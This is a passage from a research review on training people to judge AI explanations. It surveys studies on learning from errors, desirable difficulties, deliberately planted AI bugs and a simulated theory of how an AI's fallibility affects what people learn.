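The clearest evidence that people can learn from an explanation alone comes from an AI that never made a mistake, and Gajos and Mamykina say that the effect of AI errors on this learning still needs testing. The same format could backfire with a flawed AI. Someone told that avocados contain almost no fat would have to use that claim to choose a meal, which might help them remember it, and they would have no suggested answer to make them suspicious. Working through the claim might also expose the error, especially to someone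 who knows that avocados make good oil.

In the second experiment by Kumar and colleagues, wrong explanations did not cancel out the benefits of practice in mathematics. Learning gains for people who saw explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers fell between those of people who saw only correct answers and those of people who saw correct explanations. A learner can pick up a useful method from a worked solution even if it contains a multiplication error. An explanation that teaches the wrong method might do more harm.

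*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 252 people practising mathematics. Those who got AI feedback that was always correct improved more than those who got no feedback, and so did those whose feedback always contained errors. People whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly. The group whose feedback always contained errors spent longer on the task and reported more confusion, so the researchers suggest that they noticed the mistakes and thought harder.

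This would fit the idea that people learn by working on an explanation, but the experiment didn't vary whether participants noticed errors. The tests before and after practice also used the same questions, which makes them a poor measure of transfer. It is also hard to see why constant errors would help when occasional ones don't. With about 60 people in each group, some of the pattern may be chance. The half-wrong condition is also the closest to practice with a real AI, where a trainee has to work out which explanations to doubt.

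## What does research on learning from errors predict?

Research on learning from errors predicts that people can learn from a flawed explanation if they know it is wrong, work out why, and are given the correct one. If nobody points out the flaw and the learner misses it, the explanation is more likely to harm learning than help it. Even in good conditions, the gain tends to be small.

Psychologists have studied people who make a mistake and then hear the right answer, people who study someone else's mistake, and people who believe something false and later learn that it was false. The most encouraging results come from people who made their own mistakes. When a trainee reads a flawed AI explanation, the mistake is the AI's, so those results may not apply.

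### Guessing wrong and then hearing the answer

In *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning*, Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009) asked people questions they had almost no chance of answering. Some questions were about invented facts, such as "What peace treaty ended the Calumet War?" In other experiments, people saw a word such as "whale" and had to guess its partner, "mammal", which few people would think of. People either tried to answer before seeing the answer or read the question and answer together. They learned the answers better when they had first tried and failed.

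In *When and why do retrieval attempts enhance subsequent encoding?*, Grimaldi and Karpicke (2012) repeated the experiment with related pairs such as "tide–beach". On a test a few minutes later, people who had guessed before studying each pair recalled 73% of the partner words, compared with 56% for people who had only studied the pairs. But guessing made no difference for unrelated pairs such as "pillow–leaf", where both groups recalled 24%.

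Grimaldi and Karpicke think that guessing brings a set of related words to mind. Someone who tries to guess the word paired with "tide" may think of waves, surf and the ocean, which makes "beach" easier to remember when it appears. By this account, guessing should not help with a pair like "pillow" and "leaf", because the words are unrelated. If they are right, attempting a problem before seeing the answer should help a trainee who knows something about the subject more than one who knows nothing.

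The correct answer may also have to come soon after the error. In the third experiment by Grimaldi and Karpicke, guessing no longer helped if people studied the pair after a brief delay. Hays, Kornell and Bjork (2012, *When and Why a Failed Test Potentiates the Effectiveness of Subsequent Study*) also found that failed tests helped when the answer followed immediately, but mostly not when it came later. A trainer who collects judgments all day and returns the corrections the next morning might lose some of the benefit. This is a guess, because a trainee has more to remember about a physics argument than about a word pair.

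When people learn the right answers to a test, they are especially likely to correct the errors they had been most sure of, which psychologists call the hypercorrection effect. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) found this when people retook a test, though they had expected strongly held wrong answers to be hard to correct. One explanation is that people pay more attention to an answer that surprises them.

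The correction may not last. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, asked people general-knowledge questions about science and gave them the right answers. A week later, people were still more likely to have corrected their confident errors than their hesitant ones. But when they failed to correct an error, they were more likely to repeat their original answer if they had been confident in it. A trainee who was certain that a bad argument was sound might therefore do well in the days after the correction, then return to the old belief after forgetting the right answer.

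Metcalfe's 2017 review, *Learning from Errors*, concludes that it may be worth letting students make mistakes in low-stakes settings so that they do better when the stakes are high. Practice before deployment gives overseers such a setting. But the review treats corrective feedback as crucial, including an analysis of the reasoning that led to the mistake, which overseers don't get if they are told only that they were wrong.

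### Ideas are harder to correct than facts

Most of these experiments tested facts and word pairs, while an overseer has to judge reasoning. Hausman and Rhodes (2018), in *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning*, asked people questions before they studied the material. On the final test, people were more likely to repeat their errors on conceptual questions than on factual ones. Giving people the correct answers, or just telling them whether they were right, improved their scores when the same conceptual questions came up again. Hausman and Rhodes think they had probably memorised the answers without understanding the concepts.

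Research on productive failure is more encouraging about learning concepts. In this teaching method, which Manu Kapur developed, students attempt a problem before the lesson on how to solve it. For example, they might invent ways to measure how consistently a footballer scores before learning about standard deviation. Sinha and Kapur (2021) combined 53 studies and found that students who attempted problems first ended up about 0.36 standard deviations ahead of those who had the lesson first.

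It is hard to say how much of this advantage comes from making errors, because students who try to invent a measure also spend time exploring the problem and find out what they don't know. Few of the older studies allowed a proper comparison. *Learning from failure* (Darabi, Arrington and Sayilir, 2018) found 62 relevant publications from a decade of research, and only 12 reported experiments with usable statistics.

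*Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples* describes some evidence that students who study other students' failed attempts before a lesson learn more than students who go straight to the lesson, but less than students who first try the problem themselves and fail. An AI could easily supply failed attempts for trainees to study. For example, a trainee might read four wrong AI solutions to a physics problem before an instructor explains the right one. If the result carries over, the trainee would learn more than from the explanation alone, but less than from attempting the problem first.

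### When the wrong answer comes from someone else

The second experiment by Grimaldi and Karpicke shows how much the source of an error can matter. It had 120 students in four groups of 30. One group studied each word pair without guessing, and another guessed first. A third group studied a wrong pair, such as "tide–wave", before the right one. The researchers told this group that the first pair was always wrong and the second always right. The last group completed the wrong word themselves from a fragment, such as "tide–wa__".

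For related pairs, people who made their own guesses recalled 68% of the right words, compared with 57% for people who only studied the pairs and 47% for people who first saw a wrong word. The ten-point gap between seeing a wrong word and only studying the pair could be due to chance, since the reported statistics imply a 95% interval from about 22 points worse to two points better. But seeing a wrong word clearly did not help the way guessing did. People who guessed and people who saw a wrong word both spent seven seconds on each cue before they saw the right pair, so the extra time can't explain why guessing helped.

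People who completed the wrong word also remembered the right one less well. With unrelated pairs, they recalled 10% of the right words, while people who only studied the pairs recalled 22%. Typing out an error apparently isn't enough to learn from it if someone else chose the error.

This is discouraging for training with flawed explanations, because the researchers told people which pairs were wrong and supplied the right one within seconds, as a careful trainer would. But people had no reason to think about why "wave" was wrong. They also could not have found a fault in it, as a learner can in a flawed argument, because "wave" goes with "tide" at least as well as "beach" does.

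In *Learning from one's own errors and those of others*, Metcalfe and Xu (2017) put students on video calls in groups of three. An experimenter read out a general-knowledge question, one student answered, and the experimenter then gave the correct answer. For some questions, the experimenter read out the question and answer without requiring a student to respond.

In the second of their three experiments, 34 students took the final test a week later. They remembered the correct answer better when they had answered the question themselves than when they had simply heard the correct answer. The 95% interval for this advantage was 1 to 12 points when students knew in advance that they would have to answer, and 4 to 16 points when they found out only after hearing the question. When students had listened to another student answer, they did about as well as when they had simply heard the correct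 answer.

On questions that someone got wrong, students remembered the correction 6 to 28 points better if the mistake was their own. This comparison is less secure because students chose whether to answer, and those who offered a wrong answer may have known more about the topic than those who only heard it. Students who had to answer but said nothing showed no advantage over listeners, so the benefit seems to require attempting an answer.

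Students rarely picked up anyone's wrong answers. A week later, 2% to 3% of their responses to questions that another student had answered repeated that student's mistake. Students had answered about a quarter of the questions wrongly in the first session, so they repeated perhaps one in ten of the mistakes they heard. In one of the first experiment's two set-ups, students who heard another student's answer did worse than if they had heard only the correct answer. This did not happen in the other set-up or in either of the two later experiments.

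### Worked solutions with mistakes in them

The closest match to a flawed AI explanation is an erroneous worked example, a step-by-step solution with a mistake for the learner to find or study. Adams, McLaren and colleagues tested such examples on 208 middle-school students learning about decimals (*Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, 2014). The mistakes came from common misconceptions, such as thinking that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7.

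All the students worked on equivalent problems in the same tutoring system. One group identified, explained and corrected the errors of a fictional student, while the other group solved the problems themselves and got feedback. The groups did about equally well on a test straight afterwards. On a test a week later, the students who had worked on errors scored 0.62 standard deviations higher, which would put their average student ahead of about 73% of the other group.

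They were also better, by 0.49 standard deviations, at judging whether their own test answers were right. Overseers need this skill to know when to trust their own judgment. But they liked the materials less than the other group did, so a trainer who relied on satisfaction surveys would pick the less effective course.

*Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples* (McLaren, Adams and Mayer, 2015) repeated the experiment with a larger sample of 390 students and found the same pattern with a smaller effect. Again there was no clear difference on the immediate test, but a week later the group that had studied errors was 0.33 standard deviations ahead. Testing only on the day of training would have missed the benefit in both studies.

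These two experiments can't show that the errors themselves caused the learning. The students who studied errors also had to explain things, while the others had to solve problems. Having students explain correct solutions might have worked just as well.

Durkin's *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples* (2009) makes a more direct comparison, with conflicting results. In the study, 74 fourth and fifth graders compared either two correct solutions or a correct one and an incorrect one. Those who saw incorrect solutions learned the correct procedures and remembered the main ideas better. They also talked about correct concepts more often during the lessons, such as how large a decimal was.

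But *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude* (2012), Durkin's later study of 342 children, found that those who studied both incorrect and correct examples learned about as much overall as those who studied only correct ones. About 36% of the children remained highly confident when they made errors, even after roughly two hours of studying examples and answering prompts with a partner.

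The later study also tested whether showing the right and wrong solutions side by side helps. It did not help overall, and children who started with few misconceptions learned the procedures better when they saw the solutions one after another. Durkin suggests that comparing the solutions may overwhelm some learners. The contrastive explanations about exercise did help adults, but those explanations compared two short recommendations, which is easier than comparing two methods step by step.

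Studying erroneous examples has a small average benefit. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct examples or ordinary problem-solving. Learners who studied erroneous examples did better by an average of 0.136 standard deviations, enough to move an average learner from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The benefit was larger when learners had to explain the error or read an explanation of it than when there was no explanation.

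That last comparison is less certain if it rests on differences between studies, because studies that explained the errors may have differed in other ways. But it fits the nutrition and exercise experiments, in which people learned from explanations that they had to use or that addressed a likely mistake. The average also includes studies in which erroneous examples had no effect or did harm, so a trainer can't count on even a small gain.

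### Can a beginner see what is wrong?

A learner who doesn't notice an error can't learn from finding it. In *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021) gave beginners programs with either syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, or logic errors, where valid code does the wrong thing. The beginners could fix the syntax errors, but they rarely detected the logic errors, and those errors didn't help them learn.

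Language models write fluently, so most errors in their explanations will probably be of the second kind. A beginner who confuses amplitude with frequency, for example, could easily accept the violin argument.

Marking the error can partly make up for a learner's missing knowledge. Große and Renkl (2007) had students explain both correct and incorrect solutions to probability problems. Incorrect solutions helped students with more prior knowledge solve problems unlike those they had practised. Students with less knowledge did better when the researchers highlighted the error. This suggests that trainers should point out the false step at first and let trainees search for it themselves later.

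Other researchers have found different patterns. Barbieri and Silla, in *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures*, report that incorrect examples in algebra helped the students who knew least. According to The Learning Scientists' *Learning Math from Errors*, the decimal lessons by Adams and colleagues helped students at different levels of ability. In *Refuting Misconceptions*, 75 undergraduates practised fractions with a computer tutor, and those who also studied erroneous examples improved no more than the others. Among students with low prior knowledge, those who studied the erroneous examples gained slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance.

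These results may conflict less than they seem to. A student who knows little about decimals may still follow the explanation of an error that a tutor has pointed out, and may have more misconceptions to correct. The same student could struggle with an unmarked error in a long probability calculation. Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer (2025) reviewed 40 studies. *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, reports that they found the benefits depend on the learner's knowledge, the difficulty of the task, and the prompts and feedback that come with the error. Advice based only on prior knowledge is therefore likely to be wrong in some cases.

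Studying an error may also make it look familiar, and people tend to mistake familiarity for truth. Fazio's group at Vanderbilt University had students study correct and incorrect worked solutions and return a week later. The students' ability to tell correct from incorrect solutions changed only slightly, but they rated the incorrect solutions they had studied as more correct than before. Some harms of studying errors may therefore appear after a week, as the benefits did in the study by Adams and colleagues.

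### Why a false reason can outlast its correction

In studies of erroneous examples, learners usually know they are looking for a mistake. An overseer may instead read an AI's explanation, believe it, and find out later that it was false. Research on misinformation, which covers that situation, has less encouraging results.

The misinformation effect occurs when misleading information changes what people remember of something they saw or read earlier. In an experiment by Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), people watched slides of a car stopping at a stop sign. Some then answered a question that mentioned a yield sign, and many of them later thought they had seen one. Spitzer and colleagues borrow the term for the harm they expected from false explanations of buildings.

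People can keep reasoning from a claim even when they know it has been withdrawn, which is called the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. People remembered the correction, but when asked about things such as the cause of the thick smoke, many still drew on the paint and gas.

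Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and Its Resistance to Correction*, describe two possible reasons why people keep relying on a false claim after it has been corrected. People may store the claim and its correction as separate memories, and recall only the claim when asked about it later. Or they may have built the claim into their understanding of what happened. For example, someone who reads that flammable materials in a closet fed a fire, and then accepts that the closet was empty, no longer knows why there was so much smoke. They may keep the false explanation rather than leave a gap in the story.

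The second account suggests replacing the false reason as well as withdrawing it. In the fire experiments, people relied less on the paint and gas if the correction also gave them another cause, such as arson. Similarly, an instructor who only tells a trainee that the violin argument is wrong leaves the trainee with a true answer, "down", and no reason for it. If the instructor also explains the effect of the mute's mass, the trainee no longer needs the bad argument.

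People readily correct confident errors about science facts but keep using a withdrawn claim about a fire. These results differ because the tests measured different things. In the studies of confident errors, people answered the same question again, so they only had to remember one new answer. After reading about the fire, they answered new questions where the false claim was relevant. A trainee could likewise remember that one argument about a violin was wrong and still confuse amplitude with frequency in a problem about a guitar. Repeating the practice questions would not reveal this confusion, so trainers need to test people on new cases where the false reason would lead to a wrong judgment.

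Unlike people reading about a fire, overseers have the advantage of knowing beforehand that the AI makes mistakes. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) found that explicit warnings reduced the continued influence of misinformation but did not eliminate it. The warnings in the tissue experiments also only partly reduced bias transmission.

Knowing the right answer beforehand may also protect people from learning a false one. *Memory and truth* compared people who got true feedback after a wrong answer with people who got false feedback after a right one. People learned the truth better when they had been more confident in their error, but greater confidence in a right answer did not make them more likely to learn a false replacement. This protection has limits, since the medical students in the tissue experiment knew the correct rule and still adopted the AI's error.

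The effects of corrections may not last long. *Verification Learning Theory* summarises research in which corrections, media-literacy training and similar measures improved how people responded to false claims, but the effects faded within weeks or months where researchers had measured them. Lessons that taught general rules for judging claims about medical treatments still helped people a year later. This favours teaching overseers a rule such as "check that the argument concerns the quantity in the question" over correcting one argument at a time.

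### What this suggests about flawed AI explanations

These studies vary in whose error it was, whether the learner knew it was an error, and whether the learner got the right reason. The predictions below concern later unaided performance and are inferred from research on trivia, school mathematics and news reports.

| Whose error | Marked as wrong | Right reason given | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
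| Learner's | Yes | Yes | A clear gain, especially if the correction comes quickly |
| Learner's | Yes | No | Better answers to the same questions, with little gain in understanding |
| Learner's | No | Yes | A gain if the right reason makes the error obvious |
| Learner's | No | No | The learner probably repeats the error |
| AI's | Yes | Yes | A small gain, larger if the learner explains the error, and perhaps visible only after a delay |
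| AI's | Yes | No | Little gain, and the false reason may keep influencing judgment |
| AI's | No | Yes | Uncertain, since the learner may not notice that the two reasons conflict |
| AI's | No | No | Harm if the error is consistent and hard to see, but a possible gain if the learner catches it |

The evidence is strongest for errors that learners make themselves and then correct, though most of it concerns learning facts. For an AI's errors, the best-supported prediction is a small gain in learning when someone marks and explains them, because that is roughly what happened in the decimal lessons. But the errors in those lessons came from a fictional student, and learners may find it easier to doubt a student who gets decimals wrong than an AI that is usually right.

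Correcting a short answer often also marks it as wrong. If a trainee writes "up" and the instructor says "down", the trainee knows that "up" was wrong. But giving a trainee correct reasons may not show that earlier reasons were wrong. A trainee who reads a bad argument for "down" and then a sound one may think both are good. None of the experiments above tested this case directly. The architecture experiment comes close, but none of its participants studied the correct descriptions and the false reasons together.

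Learners have to notice an error to learn from it, which may also explain a puzzling result from Steinbach and colleagues. Their mathematics learners benefited from AI feedback that was always wrong, but not clearly from feedback that was wrong half the time. Nobody marked the errors, and constant errors may be easier to spot. If so, it is more important for an instructor to mark the errors of a good AI, which is wrong only occasionally, than those of a bad one.

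### Does accepting an AI's mistake make it your own?

The table lists the learner's errors and the AI's errors separately, but a trainee who confidently marks a flawed explanation as sound has also made an error. If this works like a wrong answer to a trivia question, the trainee should be surprised by the correction and remember it well. A trainer could then get some of the benefit of people's own errors by having trainees judge an explanation and say how sure they are before revealing whether it is sound.

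Judging an explanation before seeing the correction might not help. The people who completed "tide–wa__" also produced the error themselves, and they remembered the right word less well. But they only filled in missing letters and hadn't thought of the error on their own or committed to it, whereas a trainee who approves an argument has at least judged it. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same flawed explanations and corrections, but having only half of them judge each explanation before the correction. Testing everyone alone a few weeks later, on new problems where the same false reason would be tempting, would show whether judging first had helped.

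Flawed explanations might also help by making trainees doubt the AI, apart from anything trainees learn by studying the flaws. According to *Verification Learning Theory*, people learn mainly from the checks they make themselves, and they check more when they think the AI is fallible. Suppose the only trial of a sports drink studied trained athletes, and an AI judges the evidence insufficient to show that the drink helps adults who don't exercise regularly. A trainee who trusts the AI can copy that verdict, but one who doubts it has to look at who took part in the trial, and so practises a check that will be useful on other claims.

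The theory therefore predicts that people can learn more from an AI they believe is fallible than from one they believe is perfect, even if neither makes a mistake during practice, as long as a correct explanation follows every verdict. The advantage should disappear if the task forces everyone to check. So far, only simulations support this, and they can't show that people learn this way. If the theory is right, trainers could get part of the benefit by making trainees check sound explanations, without planting false ones. But trainees would still need to see real failures to learn where a particular AI goes wrong.

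## Is a flawed explanation a desirable difficulty?

A flawed explanation can be a desirable difficulty if the trainee notices that something is wrong and knows enough to work out what. An unnoticed flaw doesn't make practice harder, because a fluent false argument is easy to read, and the trainee may come away believing it. Trainers can probably get most of the benefit of a noticeable flaw more safely by setting tasks that people can't complete without checking the reasoning.

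The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulty" in 1994 for a condition that makes practice harder but improves later retention or transfer. In *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, Bjork and Bjork (2020) set two conditions for a difficulty to be desirable. It must "trigger encoding and retrieval processes that support learning", which roughly means making people take in the material more thoroughly or recall it from memory. Learners must also have the knowledge or skills to respond to it successfully.

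Bjork and Bjork count a response as successful if it brings relevant knowledge to mind, even if the answer is wrong. This may be why a failed guess can help people remember the correct answer that follows.

### Spacing, mixing and self-testing

The best-known desirable difficulty is spacing, which means leaving time between study sessions. In *Spacing effects in learning* (2008), Cepeda, Vul and colleagues taught more than 1,350 people a set of facts, had them review the facts after a gap of up to three and a half months, and tested them up to a year after that. Longer gaps improved test scores up to a point and then lowered them. The best gap was roughly one and a half to three days for a test a week after the review (about 20% to 40% of the week), and about three to five weeks for a test a year after it (5% to 10% of the year). If this carries over from learning facts to judging explanations,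 training sessions on two consecutive afternoons are too close together for evaluators who need the skill to last a year.

Mixing different kinds of problem also helps. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) describes an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor in which people learned formulas for the volumes of solids such as a truncated cone. A week later, those who had practised the formulas in mixed order solved 63% of new problems, compared with 20% for those who had practised one formula at a time.

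For self-testing, they cite Roediger and Karpicke (2006). In the short term, studying the material again seemed more effective than taking tests on it, but testing led to better recall later. Trying to recall something can work better than rereading it, even when nobody corrects the attempt.

Bjork and Bjork explain these effects by separating how well someone has learned something from how easily it comes to mind at a given moment. In their theory, the more easily it comes to mind, the less they gain from practising it again. Some forgetting between sessions therefore makes the next session more useful.

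Schmidt and Bjork argued in 1992 that easy, accurate practice can teach less than harder practice. *Learning Versus Performance* describes this gap between performance and learning, which people are bad at noticing while they learn. In one experiment that Bjork and Bjork describe, people practised three keystroke patterns and predicted how well they would do the next day. Those who had practised the patterns in mixed order predicted their scores quite accurately, while those who had practised one pattern at a time were much too confident. In another, people studied six paintings by each of 12 artists and then had to say who had painted new ones. They did better with artists whose paintings had been mixed with other artists' work, but most thought that seeing each artist's paintings together had helped more.

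An evaluator sorting sound arguments from unsound ones has a task similar to that of the people studying paintings. A trainer might therefore mix sound explanations with several kinds of flawed ones in one session, even if trainees say they would rather study one kind at a time.

### How a false explanation differs

Spacing, mixing and self-testing make people work harder on correct material, whereas a flawed explanation puts errors in the material. This difference matters most when the learner fails. Someone who can't recall a formula after a gap knows they have failed and can look it up, but someone who misses a flaw has read something false and may never know it.

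Both kinds of flaw appear in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of a language model's feedback on statistics exams. One of its examples is a student who answers €0.30 instead of 30 cents. Most students should quickly see that this answer is right, even if the feedback marks it wrong. In another case, the feedback on a question about dog and cat owners referred to birds and fish, which weren't in the question. But the model also explained when to use Pearson's and Spearman's correlations without mentioning that Spearman's is valid for ordinal variables, such as rankings. A student who doesn't already know this has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

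The paper suggests that students who confidently notice an error might even strengthen their knowledge, while convincing false explanations could "silently" give them wrong ideas. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure what students learned.

The mathematics experiment by Steinbach and colleagues offers a partial test. Learners who already knew more were better at recognising inaccurate feedback, as the second of Bjork and Bjork's conditions would suggest. But prior knowledge did not clearly change how much people learned from the feedback. Being able to spot an error may not be enough to benefit from it, or the study may have been too small to show the benefit.

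### Bugs on purpose

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) planted errors that students could find. In an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland, 917 students described what a program should do and an AI wrote the code. Whenever the code was correct, the researchers' software tried to replace it with a version with a small bug. For example, a program meant to count the negative numbers in a list might count each one twice. The researchers had warned students that the AI was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully.

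The planted bugs did prompt students to work on the code. When the first code they received had a planted bug, 68% edited it themselves before asking the AI to try again, compared with 45% when the bug was the AI's own. Their first response to a planted bug solved the problem 90% of the time, versus 51% for the AI's own bugs. This difference arose partly because the software planted bugs only in code that already worked, so students usually had less to fix.

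Pădurean and colleagues interpret the planted bugs as a manageable challenge and cite the research on desirable difficulties. Students do seem able to overcome the bugs, as a desirable difficulty requires. But every student worked with planted bugs and nobody took a later test, so the study can't show that the bugs improved learning. Students could also see from automatic tests when the code had failed. They had to find the bug, but they didn't have to suspect that there was one, which is often the harder part of an evaluator's job.

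*Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, 2026) examined flawed AI solutions that came with no such alarm, and it did measure later performance. The study followed 220 students in an algorithms course at Purdue University. Each homework had one especially hard problem, which the researchers chose because ChatGPT kept getting it wrong. For the first three homeworks, half the students solved this problem, while the others had ChatGPT solve it and then graded the solution, explaining any serious errors. The halves swapped roles for the next three.

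One problem asked for the longest roller coaster someone could build from a pile of spare parts without the track going below ground. ChatGPT's solutions didn't sort the parts first, so a student grading one had to understand why the order mattered.

On the midterm exam, the students who had graded AI solutions averaged 60.7 points out of 101, and those who had solved the problems averaged 61.8. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 4.8 points worse for the graders to 2.6 points better. This interval is probably too narrow, because the researchers assigned whole study groups rather than individuals. On a final-exam question that used the same idea as an earlier homework problem, the graders averaged 5.4 out of 15 and the solvers 5.8. Neither exam difference was significant.

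Studying flawed solutions neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt. Dickey and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the two activities equivalent. Only one of the four problems in each homework was graded, so any effect on a whole exam would have been small. The result is mildly encouraging for overseers, who need practice at judging, because this practice didn't detectably hurt students' problem-solving. But the exams didn't ask students to judge solutions, so we don't know whether the graders got better at that.

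### Making a hard flaw manageable

A trainer can help trainees find a flaw without replacing it with an easier one. Bjork (2016), in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, says that learners can succeed by using prior knowledge and the cues available at the time. An instructor could tell a trainee that the false step is somewhere in the second paragraph, and stop giving such hints as the trainee improves.

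*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested a more active kind of help, though for students' own errors. An AI tutor responded to each mistake by asking questions until the student reached the right answer. This improved learning on the practised skills and made students less frustrated. Explaining the mistake did not reliably work better than showing the correct answer. Students with the questioning tutor spent nearly twice as long practising, which may account for some of their advantage. Still, a trainee who has missed a flaw might learn more from an instructor who asks "which quantity is this sentence about?" than from one who explains the error straight away.

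### Can an AI be too accurate to learn from?

The most explicit argument that an AI's errors can help people learn is *Verification Learning Theory*, which Christoph Trattner of the University of Bergen published in October 2026. People may learn less from an AI that is always right because they can copy it, a possibility Trattner calls the accuracy paradox.

The theory concerns people who judge whether evidence supports a claim. They see an AI's verdict, give their own answer, and then read a correct explanation from another source. A "check" is an attempt to apply the relevant rule to the evidence before reading that explanation. An attempt that leads to the wrong answer still counts, but copying a correct verdict from the AI does not.

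Whether people check depends partly on the task. In the sports-drink example, the claim was about adults who don't exercise regularly, but the trial studied athletes. A trainee who only has to give a verdict can copy the AI's without checking it.

The trainer could instead ask which change to the trial would alter the verdict:

- studying adults who don't exercise regularly
- studying younger athletes
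- running the trial for ten weeks instead of eight
- measuring performance by cycling instead of running

This task requires checking. The AI's verdict doesn't contain the answer, so the trainee has to work out that the problem is who took part.

With a copyable task, people decide for themselves whether to check, so it matters how reliable they think the AI is. Their estimate starts from what someone has told them and changes as they see its verdicts turn out right or wrong:

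*estimated reliability = (κ × stated reliability + number of right verdicts) / (κ + number of verdicts)*

Here κ is the weight the person gives the statement, measured in verdicts. Suppose an instructor says that an AI is right 80% of the time, and a trainee gives this as much weight as ten verdicts (κ = 10). After ten right verdicts, the trainee's estimate is (10 × 0.8 + 10) / (10 + 10), or 90%. After eight right and two wrong, it is (10 × 0.8 + 8) / (10 + 10), still 80%.

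A warning should therefore wear off if the AI keeps being right, while real errors keep trainees doubtful. If a trainee gives the same statement only as much weight as two verdicts, ten correct verdicts would raise their estimate of the AI's accuracy to 97%.

In the strict version of the theory, people also learn the same amount from every check, whatever prompted it. Doubt then helps them learn only by making them check, so it shouldn't matter once the task requires everyone to check.

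### What the simulations show

Trattner simulated people who practised on 24 claims over three weekly sessions and judged new claims alone 90 days later. He repeated the simulation with 1,000 sets of assumptions about things such as how quickly people forget.

| Practice | Claims checked | Gain in later accuracy | Range for the middle 80% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI always right, copyable task | 16% | – | – |
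| Warning of errors, but AI always right, copyable task | 40% | 2.4 points | 0.6 to 7.7 |
| Warning and real errors, copyable task | 57% | 3.6 points | 0.9 to 10.4 |
| AI always right, check-requiring task | 100% | 5.8 points | 1.3 to 13.9 |

The gains are medians, in percentage points, compared with the group in the first row. Guessing would give an accuracy of 33%.

The model assumes that checking teaches more than reading an explanation, so the conditions with more checks had to do better. These figures are therefore not evidence about real people, but the simulations do show how much the size of the gains depends on the assumptions.

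These results depend mainly on how much people learn from reading a correct explanation without checking it first. In the simulations above, this was at most 30% of what they learned when they checked. If it is 60%, the gain from a task that requires checking falls to 1.0 point, the gain from real errors to 0.5 and the gain from a warning to 0.3. Trattner says a low figure is least plausible for novices, who learn well from studying worked examples. Trainees who are new to a subject might therefore gain little from doubting the AI, as long as they read the explanations carefully.

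The simulations also reproduce the mismatch between performance and learning. Among people who believed the AI was always right, those who scored higher during practice tended to do worse 90 days later (a median correlation of −0.31), because their high scores came from copying the AI.

The assumption that doubt makes people check also needs testing. In the tissue experiments, many students knew that the AI made mistakes but still followed its wrong advice. They may have checked more than people who believed the AI was perfect, but if so, it wasn't enough to protect them. Trattner accepts that this part of the theory would be wrong if people who rate an AI as less reliable don't check it more.

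### Does doubt do anything else?

Doubt might also make people check more thoroughly or pay more attention to the correction. People might instead learn from the errors themselves, perhaps because a surprising correction is memorable. In that case, warning them about errors that never appear would teach them nothing. Trattner compares these accounts' predictions with those of his own.

| How people learn | Check-requiring task, AI always right | Warning only, copyable task | Warning only, check-requiring task | Real errors, check-requiring task |
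|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt only prompts checks | Gain | Gain | No effect | No effect |
| Doubt also deepens learning | Gain | Gain | Small gain | Small gain |
| People learn only from corrected errors | No effect | No effect | No effect | Gain |
| The task and the errors teach separately | Gain | No effect | No effect | Gain |

The first two columns compare practice with an always-right AI on a task that can be done by copying. The last two make the same comparison on a task that requires checking.

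The clearest way to distinguish Trattner's account from its closest rival is to give all participants a task that requires checking, with the same correct verdicts, but tell only half of them that the AI makes mistakes. If doubt works only by prompting checks, both halves should do equally well months later. If it also deepens learning, the warned half should do better.

This comparison would need a large study. Even when Trattner assumed that doubt doubled what people learned from each check, the simulated difference between the halves was only about 0.9 points, because everyone had already learned the rules well. Ruling out a difference of more than two points would take about 530 people in each half, and ruling out more than one point would take about 2,100. The effect would be easier to detect if people had fewer practice claims. With three claims per rule instead of eight, the simulated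 difference rose to 2.2 points.

A trainer deciding whether to plant errors would care more about the last column, which compares real errors with no errors when everyone has to check. That comparison is harder to interpret, because when the AI's verdict is wrong, the trainee has to find the right one before working out what would change it, and any gain might come from that extra work.

Seeing errors might also make people warier without making them better at judging. In one simulation of this, people got 9.8 points worse on claims they should have accepted and about four points better on claims they should have rejected. An evaluator like this would catch more bad outputs by rejecting more of everything. Any test of such training therefore needs plenty of sound explanations as well as flawed ones.

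### The correct explanation that has to follow

Trattner's argument applies only when a correct, independent explanation follows every claim and names the rule that decides it. An instructor can often provide one during practice, but such explanations are rare in live use. The theory therefore gives no reason to think that working with an unreliable AI will gradually make evaluators better judges. Trattner also excludes everyday oversight in which errors go unnoticed.

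The flawed explanations in the architecture experiment and the wrong verdicts in the tissue experiments came without such corrections, so neither result is evidence for or against the theory. In the news study by Rani and colleagues, people who talked to an AI that argued for the right answer showed no lasting improvement, which is consistent with the accuracy paradox. But the AI supplied the explanations, and the study didn't include a less accurate AI for comparison.

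The theory also assumes that people know which rule applies to a new claim. A trainee who has learned to ask who took part in a trial may still not think to ask this when an AI summarises a study of a reading app. Red-teamers are further outside the theory's scope because they have to come up with the cases as well as judge them.

### Are the errors needed?

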